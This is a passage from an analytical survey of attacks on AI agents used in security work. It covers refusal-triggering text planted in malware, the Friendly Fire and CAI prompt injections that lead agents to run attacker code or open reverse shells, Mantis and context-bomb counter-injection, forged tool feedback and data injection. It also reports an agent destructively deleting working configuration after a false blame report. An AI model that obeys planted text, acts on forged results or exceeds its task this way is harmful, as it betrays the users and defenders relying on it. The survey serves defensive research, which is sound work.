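Text aimed at an AI analyst must be readable when it reaches the model, but it doesn't have to be readable in the original file. Some pipelines decrypt strings or unpack code before consulting the model, and they could uncover a message that a search of the original file would miss. Fetterman argues that such text must always be plaintext and is therefore always detectable, but to catch a message hidden this way, a defender has to search the text that the model receives.

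Readable text can also be hard to recognise as an attack. A search for messages to AI models would find FRUITSHELL's comment but miss one that describes a password-stealing function as a backup routine. Only a comparison with the code would expose the false description. In Check Point Research's *PuzzleMask* (2026), researchers concealed instructions in ordinary prose, and the small models they used for screening passed the text as safe in every trial.

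The 84 samples can't settle the question because of how Talos searches for such malware. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes the Talos toolkit, which applies up to 24 filters to information about files without downloading or running the files. One filter looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems. A collection built this way leaves out any messages the filter fails to recognise. Fetterman's claim is therefore plausible for open messages to an AI, but the samples don't support it for false descriptions or concealed instructions.

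### Text that provokes a refusal

Language models decline certain requests, such as for help building a nuclear weapon. A malware author can exploit this by putting such a request in a file, hoping the model will refuse to continue before it assesses the code. The attack only requires the model to treat the text as a request it should decline, not to obey an order or believe a false statement.

ESET, a Slovak security company, found an example in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The script installs MATCHBOIL, a malware downloader that only this group uses. A comment in the script contains a request for help with making a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker.

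ESET infers that the group expected an AI system among the target's defences. The inference is reasonable, because the comment has no function in the program, and in other recent attacks the group's malware checked whether well-known analysis tools were running. This is evidence of the group's intent, but ESET does not identify any scanner that stopped because of the comment, so there is no evidence that the technique defeated a product. It may still have worked elsewhere, since researchers can only describe samples that somebody caught.

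ESET recounts a similar case in which Socket, a company that monitors public software packages, found malicious packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. The packages had fake system instructions and text about forbidden topics ahead of the harmful code. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an analysis of what appears to be the same malware. According to this analysis, the text seems to target tools that give a model the beginning of a file. Another company, StepSecurity, found a message in the same campaign telling the model to report the package as clean. The attackers apparently tried both to make the model refuse the analysis and to make it give a false verdict.

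Forged error messages can serve the same purpose as forbidden topics. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* describes macOS.Gaslight, malware that the research group SentinelLabs linked to North Korea in June 2026. The malware contains 38 fake system messages that imitate the internal notices of an AI triage tool. They give false feedback about the state of the tool, reporting expired access tokens, memory and disk errors and repeated failures. SentinelLabs believes they were meant to make an agent abandon or refuse the analysis. Apple's built-in malware scanner, XProtect, flagged the file by signature matching, which doesn't depend on a language model completing the analysis.

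Refusals can disrupt security work even when nobody triggers them deliberately. Cisco Talos reports that during a breach at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data. The Indian Express describes tests in which defenders found that planting deliberate triggers could stop attacking agents. Neither case involved malware analysis, but together they make it plausible that GuardBreaker would stop some scanners.

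### When the model gives no verdict

If a pipeline blocks a file only when the model labels it malicious, an attacker can get malware through without a false verdict by causing a refusal, a timeout or an unreadable answer. In Cloudflare's experiment, two of the three frontier models sometimes returned refusals or garbled text when a script contained 1,000 comments. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers when it calculated detection rates by comment share, so a pipeline that counted those answers as clean would miss more malware than those rates indicate.

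A refusal can't count as a clean result, because the model hasn't assessed the code. It may even be a sign of malware. Suppose one in 1,000 incoming files is malicious, and the model refuses one in 100 malicious files but only one in 10,000 harmless ones. About one in eleven refused files would then be malicious, which is enough to justify holding a refused file for another check but not deleting it. A real pipeline would have different figures, especially if it routinely handles forensic data that models tend to refuse.

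ESET advises companies to find out what their tool does when it refuses or can't complete a task. It also recommends treating missing output as a trigger for further checks and never letting one model alone decide whether code is safe, according to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026). A second language model adds little protection if the same comment makes it refuse too, so at least one of the checks should work differently. In Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026), ESET's Juraj Janosik lists behavioural analysis, reputation systems and sandboxing (running a program in isolation to see what it does). Janosik adds that some of these methods are cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model.

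Sending every refusal to a person would create another weakness. ESET warns that attackers could steer AI agents towards actions that need human review and exploit the delay. To involve analysts less often, the pipeline can first remove comments and ask the model again, or run the file in a sandbox. It should record the file as unanalysed until one of these checks produces a result.

### Hostile code that the reviewing agent runs

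In its 2025 article on Skynet, Check Point also asked how far anyone could trust a model that reads hostile files and has permission to run commands. In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, demonstrated the danger with an attack called Friendly Fire.

In Milanov and Khlaaf's test, a user asks a coding agent to assess the security of a third-party software library, which is an ordinary defensive task. They used geopy, a popular Python library for finding geographic coordinates, but said almost any project would do. They tested two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each in a mode that lets the agent approve many of its own commands. In these modes, a classifier lets the agent run commands that seem safe and pauses it when a command seems risky (The Hacker News, 2026). Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6,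 Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5.

The researchers added instructions to the library's documentation, including README files that seemed to belong to its routine security tools. While reviewing the project, the agent read these files and ran a malicious program that came with the library, without warning the user or asking for approval. This is remote code execution, meaning an outsider's code runs on the victim's computer. According to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*, the same planted material worked unchanged on all four models.

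AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* notes that the Friendly Fire attack needed no plugins or configuration files, where a careful user might look for something that changes an agent's behaviour. The instructions were in the material the user had asked the agent to read, so the user could not have kept them from the agent without limiting the review.

The approval mode probably failed because the command suited the task. Reviewers often run a project's own tests and security checks, so a command to start one looks harmless unless someone examines the program behind it. Most conventional alarms probably would not have triggered either, because the agent had permission to run programs. A malware detector could still flag the program or its behaviour, but an attacker can write a new program that matches no known signature.

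A demonstration like this shows that an attack can work, but not how often it would succeed against companies' own set-ups. The attack also depends on the self-approving mode, which users have to turn on. If the agent asked before every command, the user would have a chance to stop the attack, although someone who trusts the project's documentation might still approve the command. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had replied to ITPro's request for comment by the time it published.

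Experts disagree about what follows from the result. Roey Eliyahu, the head of Salt Security, told ITPro that an attack that works unchanged on two companies' products reveals a structural property of these agents that nobody can patch in the model. The AI Now Institute urges governments to reconsider using such agents for cyber defence in national security and critical infrastructure. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI told ITPro that the finding shouldn't rule out using AI for defensive work.

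The disagreement depends largely on whether operators can make a successful attack harmless. Malware analysts already run dangerous samples on isolated machines that they can erase afterwards. A code-review agent could work the same way, on a machine with no passwords, no access to other systems and little or no internet connection. Friendly Fire would then give an attacker control of a nearly empty computer. Isolation would make some reviews harder, because an agent often needs to download other software before it can test a library. It also would not protect the review itself from manipulation, since a program running beside the agent could alter the agent's files and test results before the agent wrote its report.

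## Instructions that stop or hijack penetration-testing agents

Unlike a code-review agent, which can often work without running the code, a penetration-testing agent has to send commands to the target and act on the replies. It usually runs on a machine with many hacking tools and has unrestricted use of a terminal. Whoever controls the target can therefore influence a program that can run commands on the tester's computer.

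### From a web page to a command on the tester's machine

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) traced an attack of this kind on CAI, an open framework for building security agents. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, and Rynning found and reported the flaw.

The agent first requests a web server's headers, which look ordinary. It then requests the full page, which contains a note that imitates a system message. The note reports a vulnerability and includes an encoded command for any reader whose task is to exploit it. CAI's harness wraps the page in markers with an instruction to treat its contents as data, then adds it to the history.

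Next, the agent reports that it has found a vulnerability and decodes the command to see what it does. The command would open a reverse shell, a connection that gives the server control of the command line on the tester's machine. The agent prepares to run the command anyway, since its instructions are to exploit what it finds. The researchers intercept it at this point, less than 20 seconds after the first request.

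The agent does what a good tester might do until the last step, when it runs the decoded command. An encoded command on a web page can be a trace of an earlier intruder, and decoding it does no harm. But an exploit should give the tester control of the target, and this command gives the target control of the tester's machine. A harness could check for commands that offer the target a shell, because a tester's machine rarely has a good reason to run one.

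Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning argue that the markers made the page look more trustworthy to the model. They report no comparison with unmarked pages, so the experiment shows only that the markers failed to stop the attack. In some of their other variants, the page imitated the marker that ends a tool's output, the same forged structure that worked against log summaries.

### Fourteen variants and four layers of defence

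Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tried 14 variants of the attack, ten times each. They report a 100% success rate, meaning that every variant worked at least once. The attacks succeeded in 128 of 140 attempts, or 91.4%. Plain commands worked in all 20 attempts, and instructions disguised as code comments worked in seven of ten. They call the tested systems unprotected but elsewhere describe the same attacks as beating guardrails that were already active, so the starting level of protection is unclear.

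One variant, which needed no reverse shell, led the agent to send the server its environment variables, including an API key. An attacker who ran a tempting fake target could collect such keys from many testers.

The developers then added four layers of protection:

- The agent can run inside a container, an isolated and disposable environment on the tester's machine.
- A filter examines web replies for signs of injection before the model reads them.
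- The harness refuses to save scripts that decode and run hidden commands.
- Further checks, some of which use a language model, examine what goes into the agent and block outgoing requests that would reveal its settings.

With these in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded, and the checks added 12.3 milliseconds on average. However, the attempts used the same 14 attacks that the developers had studied when building the defences. One filter rule matches a phrase from the team's planted text, so an attacker could get past it by rewording the text, though another layer might still catch the attack. The paper also reports a false alarm rate below 0.1% but doesn't describe the harmless pages used to measure it, which matters because the tool's normal work involves pages full of suspicious commands.

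Later work gives reason to doubt that the zero would hold against an attacker who adapts. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) examined offensive security agents more broadly and ran code on the operator's machine, often despite several layers of sandboxing and guardrails. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary code that checked the model's output before releasing it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. That study measured leaked secrets, which are easier to recognise in an output than harmful commands, but it still suggests that CAI's protections that block an action are more reliable than those that ask a model to spot a trick.

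### Mantis and the defensive use of injection

A defender can use the same weakness against an intruder's agent. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduces Mantis, an early system for doing this. Mantis assumes that the defender doesn't know which model the attacker uses or which real flaw in the defended machine the attacker might find.

Mantis places decoy services beside the real ones, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins and a login page that displays a database error, which suggests to an attacker that SQL injection will work. Mantis waits until the agent has broken into a decoy, then adds instructions to the decoy's next reply. Terminal control codes and HTML comments hide the instructions from human visitors, but the agent still reads them because it processes the raw reply.

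The delay has two purposes. Pasquini and colleagues treat the break-in as evidence of hostile intent, and they found agents easier to steer once an attack seemed to be succeeding. Text that congratulated the agent on its progress and offered a final step worked better than an order to ignore earlier instructions. Direct overrides also did poorly in the results from logs.

In active mode, the final step opens a reverse shell from the attacker's machine to the defender. Models often recognised the command as malicious when they saw it in full, so Mantis had them download and run it without reading it. In passive mode, the instructions send the agent into a tarpit, a fake file system with endless folders. Each folder listing can contain thousands of names, and the attacker pays for the model to process them.

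Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three attacking agents, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three practice machines that the training site HackTheBox rates "very easy". Without Mantis, the agents captured the secret string in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the agent and the machine. With Mantis, they succeeded in fewer than 3% of runs, and Mantis achieved its own goal in about 95%. Mantis failed mostly when an agent made mistakes in attacking the login page and moved to the real service, so it never received the instructions.

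Using easy machines makes the test harder for the defence, because the agent can quickly find a real way in. But in active mode, a run apparently ended as soon as the reverse shell opened. If the attacker's agent runs in a container, the defender might gain little from that shell, and the agent could carry on to the real target. The attackers' low success rate in active mode therefore partly reflects an assumption that a reverse shell ends the attack.

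The models date from 2024, and the agents had no instructions to expect decoys. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about Mantis could filter out its phrases or tell their agents to avoid its decoys. They think Mantis would still raise costs for attackers, who would need people to supervise agents they had hoped to leave alone.

### Context bombs

Malware authors had already used forbidden topics to make AI analysts refuse, and the security company Tracebit adapted the idea for defence. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes short texts that trigger the safety mechanisms of an attacking model or of the company that hosts it. Tracebit puts the text in a canary, here a fake entry in a store of passwords and keys. Reading the entry alerts the defender and may stop the agent.

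An alert alone may come too late. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that in Tracebit's previous tests, the best models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and canaries gave defenders a head start of about eight minutes.

Tracebit built an Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. It gave each agent a low-privilege key and told it to explore fully and do as much as it could without destroying anything. Tracebit compared runs in a clean account with runs in the same account after adding one canary containing a context bomb. The table shows the results Tracebit highlights for each of the five models and the averages across all five, from 152 runs in total.

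| Model | Outcome | Clean account | With context bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack path | 90% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any attack path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack path | 80% | 22% |
| All five | Administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| All five | Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
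| All five | Any attack path | 91% | 15% |

Chance can't explain differences this large, but with about 15 runs per model in each condition, a true success rate of nearly 20% could still produce zero successes. The test also lacked a third condition with an ordinary canary without the text. Cox reports that agents did less damage when Tracebit warned them about possible deception, so an agent that noticed a decoy might also have become more careful. This probably accounts for little of the effect, because Tracebit gave no such warning in either half of the July comparison.

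The text that stops an agent depends on the model. Dangerous biological topics stopped Opus and Gemini, while topics politically sensitive in China, written in Chinese, worked on Chinese models hosted by Chinese companies. Tracebit mostly avoided hacking as a topic because an agent that reaches the canary has already shown it will hack. Many strings that caused a refusal on their own failed in the middle of an attack, when the model had already read tens of thousands of tokens. Tracebit therefore screened candidates in a small simulated account and took only the best to the full test. Because the results come from these selected texts, one that a defender wrote without testing would probably work less often.

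A company's own agents can also read a context bomb. Tracebit suggests choosing a text that affects other developers' models, and points out that an agent repairing one fault has less reason than an intruder to read every secret. That argument doesn't apply to an agent investigating the canary's alert, because it may well open the entry to see what the intruder saw.

Tracebit sells canaries and now offers context bombs as a product option, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The July tests included no OpenAI models and no models stripped of their safeguards. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, considers the second omission a growing gap because more attackers will run models without guardrails on their own computers.

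### The October tests

Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reported new results for the trade publication SecurityWeek. These tests also came from Tracebit, so they are not an independent check of the July figures, and they tested a different method. In Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), the term "context bomb" covers nine kinds of trap that waste an agent's time, steer it away from real targets or persuade it to reveal what it is doing. Tracebit excluded every run in which a model refused or its host blocked it.

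The company ran seven models through 773 assessments and compared the added traps against a baseline of ordinary canaries, which was fairer than the clean account used in July. With all nine traps in place, agents completed an average of 0.23 objectives per run, down 91% from 2.48. They reached at least one objective in 13 of 70 runs, down from 70 of 71.

Townsend's article highlights a 23-fold increase in the model bill per completed objective. Most of the increase comes from the drop in completed objectives, since the bill per run rose only 1.6 to 3.9 times. A defender who applied the 23-fold figure to each attempted attack would overestimate the deterrent.

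One trap was a fake penetration-test report that labelled real targets as canaries. When it was the only trap, two of 40 runs by four of the models succeeded, down from 39 of 40. Because the report contained false information, these results are better evidence about false feedback than about refusal. OpenAI's Astra was much harder to stop. It reached an objective in eight of ten runs with all nine traps in place, though its average run took 81 minutes instead of nine.

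### Refusal, hijacking and better resistance to injection

A refusal stops an agent's work, whereas a hijacked agent continues working for someone else. The refusal may come from the model's training or from a separate filter run by the company that hosts it. In one of Tracebit's July examples, DeepSeek's service returned a content error and the run ended. The effect can last because the forbidden text stays in the agent's history. Andy Smith, Tracebit's chief executive, told Wired that agents struggle to recover once the text is in their context, according to The Indian Express. An attacker could get around this by having the harness delete that entry and resume, or by starting again and avoiding that secret.

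If developers managed to train models never to follow instructions found in tool output, orders like those in the CAI attack would fail. Forbidden topics would still trigger a host's filter if it scanned all text regardless of who wrote it. Learned refusals are less certain, because a model that treated the text purely as data would have no request to decline. Against hosted models, refusal triggers that depend on a filter are therefore more likely than hijacking to survive better injection resistance. Tracebit's July strings might still lose some of their effect, since many of them worked better with added injection phrases.

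Hosts also have a reason to make their filters more selective, because filters that stop intruders can also stop defenders. Hugging Face found this when its cloud model refused to analyse evidence from a breach. A filter that accounted for the source of text would help defenders and weaken context bombs.

The evidence suggests the opposite for models that attackers run themselves. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models*, published in September 2026, compared Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-27B with an "abliterated" version, whose weights a third party had edited to make refusals less likely. The July strings stopped neither version, but a planted order to halt stopped both in initial tests, even though the edited version's system prompt told it to treat its operator as the only authority. Removing a model's refusals evidently does not always make it better at ignoring planted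 orders.

Across 82 runs, the edited configurations also gained administrator access less often than the original, at 2.3% against 20.5%. Tracebit cautions that the set-ups differed in other ways, so the editing may not be the cause. Both rates are far below the 93% that Opus 4.8 reached in July, which suggests that attackers who choose a small local model to avoid context bombs currently get a much less capable one.

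Models still could not reliably resist hijacking in the spring of 2026. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret they held, although Claude took longer. Even an agent that ignored every injected order would have to follow leads, or it would miss real flaws. Mantis can exploit this by using a service's name and version line to hint that the service has a particular flaw, though Pasquini and colleagues concede that this may not count as prompt injection.

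### The dispute over hacking back

Mantis's active mode is a form of hacking back, in which the victim of an attack breaks into the attacker's computer. Pasquini and colleagues accept that legal and ethical problems limit its use, and they ran their own experiments on isolated machines. Computer-misuse laws in many countries forbid unauthorised access and make no general exception for victims. The attacking computer may also belong to an innocent person, since intruders often work from machines they have already taken over. A reverse shell would then give the defender control of that person's system.

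They reply that the decoy checks a visitor's intent first. A visitor receives the instructions only after exploiting a deliberate flaw, and a person who does so by hand won't normally see them. This is a fair argument for the login page, because SQL injection is rarely accidental. It is much weaker for the file server, where an anonymous login is enough to trigger the instructions, and an internet-wide survey or a curious employee's agent could log in that way. An authorised tester's agent would fall for either decoy. Even with proof of hostile intent, the defender would still not know who owns the attacking machine.

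Pasquini and colleagues suggest that Mantis could alert a person once the shell opens and let them decide what to do. The person would decide before any search or seizure of the machine, but after the defender's code has run on it.

In practice, a careful attacker can make the counterattack nearly worthless by isolating the agent. CAI's developers offer legitimate testers this protection through containers, which criminals can use too. An isolated agent may still expose something valuable, such as the API key for its model, but the defender would face the same legal question about using it.

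Pasquini and colleagues present the tarpit as the more general defence because it can hold an agent without running the defender's code on anybody else's computer, which is a legal advantage, and because it still wastes the attacker's time and money when the agent is isolated. Context bombs have the same legal advantage, but they only stop the agent and don't run up its costs.

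## False results that mislead an agent without giving it orders

Even a penetration-testing agent that never followed instructions found in a tool's output would have to read the result of each command to choose the next one. If a scan shows a closed port, the agent tries another. If an exploit returns an error, it tries another exploit, and if the exploit returns a list of passwords, it writes up the finding. A defending agent also depends on results, for example when it closes a ticket because a test shows that a repair worked.

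An adversary who falsifies a result can change the agent's next step without giving an order. The agent's reasoning may be sound apart from the false result it started from.

### Four kinds of false feedback

- False success wrongly shows that an action worked or that a query returned the right answer, as when the billing server confirmed that it had stopped a process that kept running. The agent may then move on too early.
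- False failure wrongly shows that something didn't work. A login page might report a bad password after an attack that actually got in. The agent may abandon a correct approach or try to repair something that isn't broken.
- Forged metadata gives content a false author, identifier or origin. The agent may then trust an outsider's comment as if a colleague had written it.
- A false lead is evidence of an opportunity that doesn't exist, such as code that looks exploitable but is safe. Each step yields just enough to justify the next, so the agent keeps spending effort on it.

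One observation can fit several of these descriptions. A decoy login that appears to work is a false success, and it also becomes a false lead if the agent then explores the fake system behind it.

False results can mislead an agent without persuasive language. Zhan and colleagues wrote the false passages in their search experiment in three styles. Passages in the neutral tone of a news agency led to wrong verdicts 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% for formal passages full of citations and 36.9% for rumours. Most status messages and log lines are at least as neutral as a news report, so an agent may easily accept forged ones.

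### When a working exploit appears to fail

*ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested false results on penetration-testing agents. The researchers placed a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between each agent and Juice Shop, a practice web shop with deliberate flaws. The shop kept its flaws and handled every request normally, but the proxy altered some of the replies. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in the same harness and paired each run that had altered replies with one that had none, for a total of 225 pairs. A run counted as a success only if the agent obtained evidence of the flaw, reported it, and its recorded actions supported the report.

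In the SQL injection task, the proxy replaced the result of every successful attack it recognised with a failed login or an empty search result. The success rate fell from 44.0% to zero. In another task, the agent could read a different customer's shopping basket, but the proxy made the basket look like the agent's own for the first two reads. Success fell only from 45.3% to 40.0%. In the last task, the shop put a password hash (a scrambled form of a password) in the token it issues at login, and the proxy removed the hash from the first token. Success fell from 84.0% to 58.7%.

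The agents probably coped better with the basket and the token because the true evidence returned when they tried again. The experiment can't confirm this, since the tasks differed in both the type of flaw and how long the deception lasted. The results for individual models are also noisy because each model had 15 pairs per task. On the token task, for example, GPT-5.5's result fell by 53 percentage points while GLM-5.2's rose by about seven.

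False failure results made the agents do more work. In the SQL injection task, they took a median of 14 more actions than in the paired runs, and nine more of their actions were repeats. In 19 of the 75 altered runs, the agent changed its type of attack, moved to another part of the site or tried an independent check, but it never recovered the proof. Recovering it was possible, because the proxy missed requests that encoded their characters differently. More time didn't help. In a separate test with twice the time limit, agents reported an SQL injection flaw in 16 of 18 unaltered runs and in none of the altered ones. A company that had paid for such a test would get a report that omitted the flaw, along with a long record of work that looked diligent.

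A false report of failure can also lead an agent to damage something that works. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 365 tasks in which an agent's correct work is falsely blamed for a later problem. The agent had records supporting the work but could not access the facts that would have disproved the accusation. In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's certificate setting for a fault. The agent recognised that deleting the setting would disable secure connections, but deleted it anyway and caused an outage.

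In an experiment with 14 models running in Claude Code, agents that received false reports of failure damaged correct work in up to 60.06% of runs. Some of these reports came as messages from colleagues, and deferring to a colleague is different from believing a false test result, so the experiment is weaker evidence about false feedback from tools. It still shows that an agent may act on a reported failure even after finding evidence against it.

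### When a query succeeds but the answer is wrong

A tool can run without an error and still return a false answer. In an example from *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026), an agent asks a tool which store had the highest revenue, and the tool returns the right amount with the wrong store's name. The amount is reasonable, so the agent has to check the table's rows, which Tao and Yin left unchanged, to detect the swap.

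A GPT model attempted 118 data-analysis tasks in each of three agent frameworks. It succeeded at 92% to 99% of them when the answers it received were true, and false answers lowered these rates by 26 to 39 percentage points.

Checks helped agents recover from false evidence when they returned clean data, but not when all the relevant data was false. In a controlled test on 24 tasks, agents that had received false evidence either started again or reviewed their earlier work, with each method tried twice per task. With clean evidence, all 48 fresh attempts and 47 of the 48 reviews gave the right answer. When all the relevant evidence was false, neither method ever succeeded. In a further 1,572 runs where later checks could also return false data, Tao and Yin found 101 in which the agent checked the answer and still adopted the false one. In 78 of these, every relevant check had returned corrupted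 data.

The tables had at most 12 rows and the tasks weren't security work, but a response agent faces the same limit. Querying a compromised server again to check whether it has stopped a process adds almost no evidence. A network sensor outside the intruder's control might show that the process is still sending data.

### When corrupted feedback is worse than none

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received correct feedback, corrupted feedback or no useful feedback, with the same prompt, available actions and step limit. The study tested general tool use, not security work. Most of it used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and FEVER, in which the agent judges factual claims. In a small pilot, an agent solved school mathematics problems with a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results.

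Qwen2.5-7B did worse on HotpotQA with corrupted search results than with none. Its F1 score, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, was 44.8 out of 100 with correct search results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with passages from the wrong pages.

Whether to use a tool that is sometimes corrupted depends on how often that happens. Let V_clean be the average value of an episode with correct feedback, V_none the value without feedback and V_corrupt the value with false feedback. If a fraction q of episodes is corrupted, using the tool has an expected value of

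(1 − q) V_clean + q V_corrupt

This is greater than V_none when

q < (V_clean − V_none) / (V_clean − V_corrupt)

With invented values of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20, the right-hand side is 0.30 / 0.60, or 0.5, so the tool is worth using if fewer than half the episodes are corrupted. The table applies the formula to the scores Zhang and colleagues measured.

| Task and model | Correct feedback | No feedback | Corrupted feedback | Break-even share |
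|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 73% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 39% |
| Mathematics with calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

GPT-4o has the lowest break-even share because it could answer many questions from memory, so the search tool helped it less and corrupted results did more harm. Llama-3.1-8B could answer so few HotpotQA questions from memory that corrupted results could do almost no harm.

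Security agents differ from this example in two ways. A triage agent may be useless without logs, which makes V_none close to zero and favours using the tool. But V_corrupt can be far below zero if the agent might shut down a healthy payment server. If V_clean stays at 0.80 but V_none is 0 and V_corrupt is −2.40, the break-even share is only 25%.

The formula also treats corruption as equally likely in every episode, but an intruder falsifies the evidence of the intrusion. If one alert in 100 concerns a real intrusion and intruders can falsify the evidence for all of those, q is only 1%, but the agent could miss every intrusion.

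The drop under corrupted feedback partly reflects wasted effort. With passages from the wrong pages, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight allowed steps, so it may often have kept searching rather than accepted something false. False evidence could also be more convincing than these passages. When the wrong passages came from pages related to the question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still well below its score without feedback. It recovered to 39.1 when only the first search was misleading.

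Warning the agent that its tools might be unreliable raised scores by only 1.4 to 5.7 points. Zhang and colleagues also tried running every query twice and discarding results that differed too much. With Qwen2.5-7B, this check blocked every corrupted result, but the score rose by at most 5.9 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the score by up to 4.8 points. After a result was discarded, the agent had to rely on the knowledge stored in its model, which was very limited for Llama. The check would also accept a false result if an adversary returned it both times.

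### Forging the data an agent trusts

Tool output often mixes text that an outsider can write with details that a trusted service supplies. In an email, the sender writes the body, while the mail service records the sender's address. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that text in the body can lead a model to misread those details. The attacker writes text that looks like the end of one email and the start of another, with a false sender. A language model may read this as two messages, although ordinary software would treat it all as the body of one.

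Let M be the model, I its instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the text that the attacker adds to U. Instruction injection makes the model behave as if A belonged to its instructions:

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)

Agent Data Injection makes the model behave as if A belonged to the trusted data:

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

The agent continues with the user's task but acts on the attacker's data. The forged structure doesn't have to be exact. Choi and colleagues tested six models on JSON, a data format that uses quotation marks and braces to separate fields. The attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases even though the tool had escaped the attacker's quotation marks. Against GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 38.8% of cases even when dollar signs replaced the quotation marks. Manivannan and Alharthi proposed escaping the text that visitors leave in a decoy's logs,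 but these results suggest that a model may still misread the escaped text.

In one demonstration against code review agents, an outsider proposes a malicious change to a software project and puts a forged record of an earlier tool call in the description. The record shows the agent reading a harmless change, so the agent concludes that it has already reviewed the code and merges the malicious version. The attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. By default, all three asked the user to approve the merge, but the agent's explanation described the harmless change, so the user had little reason to object.

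Choi and colleagues tested defences by running GPT-5.2 on simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Planted instructions succeeded in 0.2% of attempts with no added defence and in at most 0.7% with any of the defences. The table shows how often the 108 data injection attacks succeeded.

| Added defence | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model relies on its own training | 49.1% |
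| Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier looks for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A model checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | The agent plans its actions before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random labels | The harness adds an unpredictable code to field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policy | A separate model without tools reads untrusted data | 25.0% |
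| CaMeL, normal | The system also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Rules restrict the agent's tool calls | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | The system also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

Prompt Guard 2 found nothing because the attacks contained no instructions. AlignmentCheck did little better, since an agent that acts on forged data is still doing what the user asked. Random labels stopped many attacks that forged a particular field, but not those that added a fake item to a list the agent had to process as a whole, such as payments to add up. An agent counting failed logins could likewise include a fake entry in its count.

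The results for Progent and the two weaker versions of CaMeL differ by only three attacks, which is too few to establish which of the three is best. The normal version of CaMeL also had a programming error that let some data lose its record of origin. Strict CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 86.5% for the agent with no added defence. With either Progent or random labels, the agent completed more than 80% of those tasks.

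These weren't security tasks, and the attacker knew the format of the data. That format is often easy to learn, because many agents and tools are open source or display their data to users. The test is therefore good reason to doubt that an agent that resists planted instructions will also resist forged data.

### False leads in source code

An agent that searches software for flaws forms many suspicions and has to check them one by one. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effort in 300 runs with the model Qwen3.8-Flash. Checking took 73.8% of the time, and checking one suspicion took about 11 times as much effort as forming it. On average, agents formed 32 suspicions per run and began to check 24. They gave up on 63% of the checks they started.

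The same team built RedHerring, a system that adds safe but suspicious code to a project. Each decoy is modelled on a published vulnerability and resembles a path from user input to a dangerous operation, but a condition that no input can meet blocks the operation. An agent that spends time on decoys has less time to find real flaws, so the defender doesn't need to know where the real flaws are.

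In one version, the input x must satisfy

x² ≡ A (mod N)

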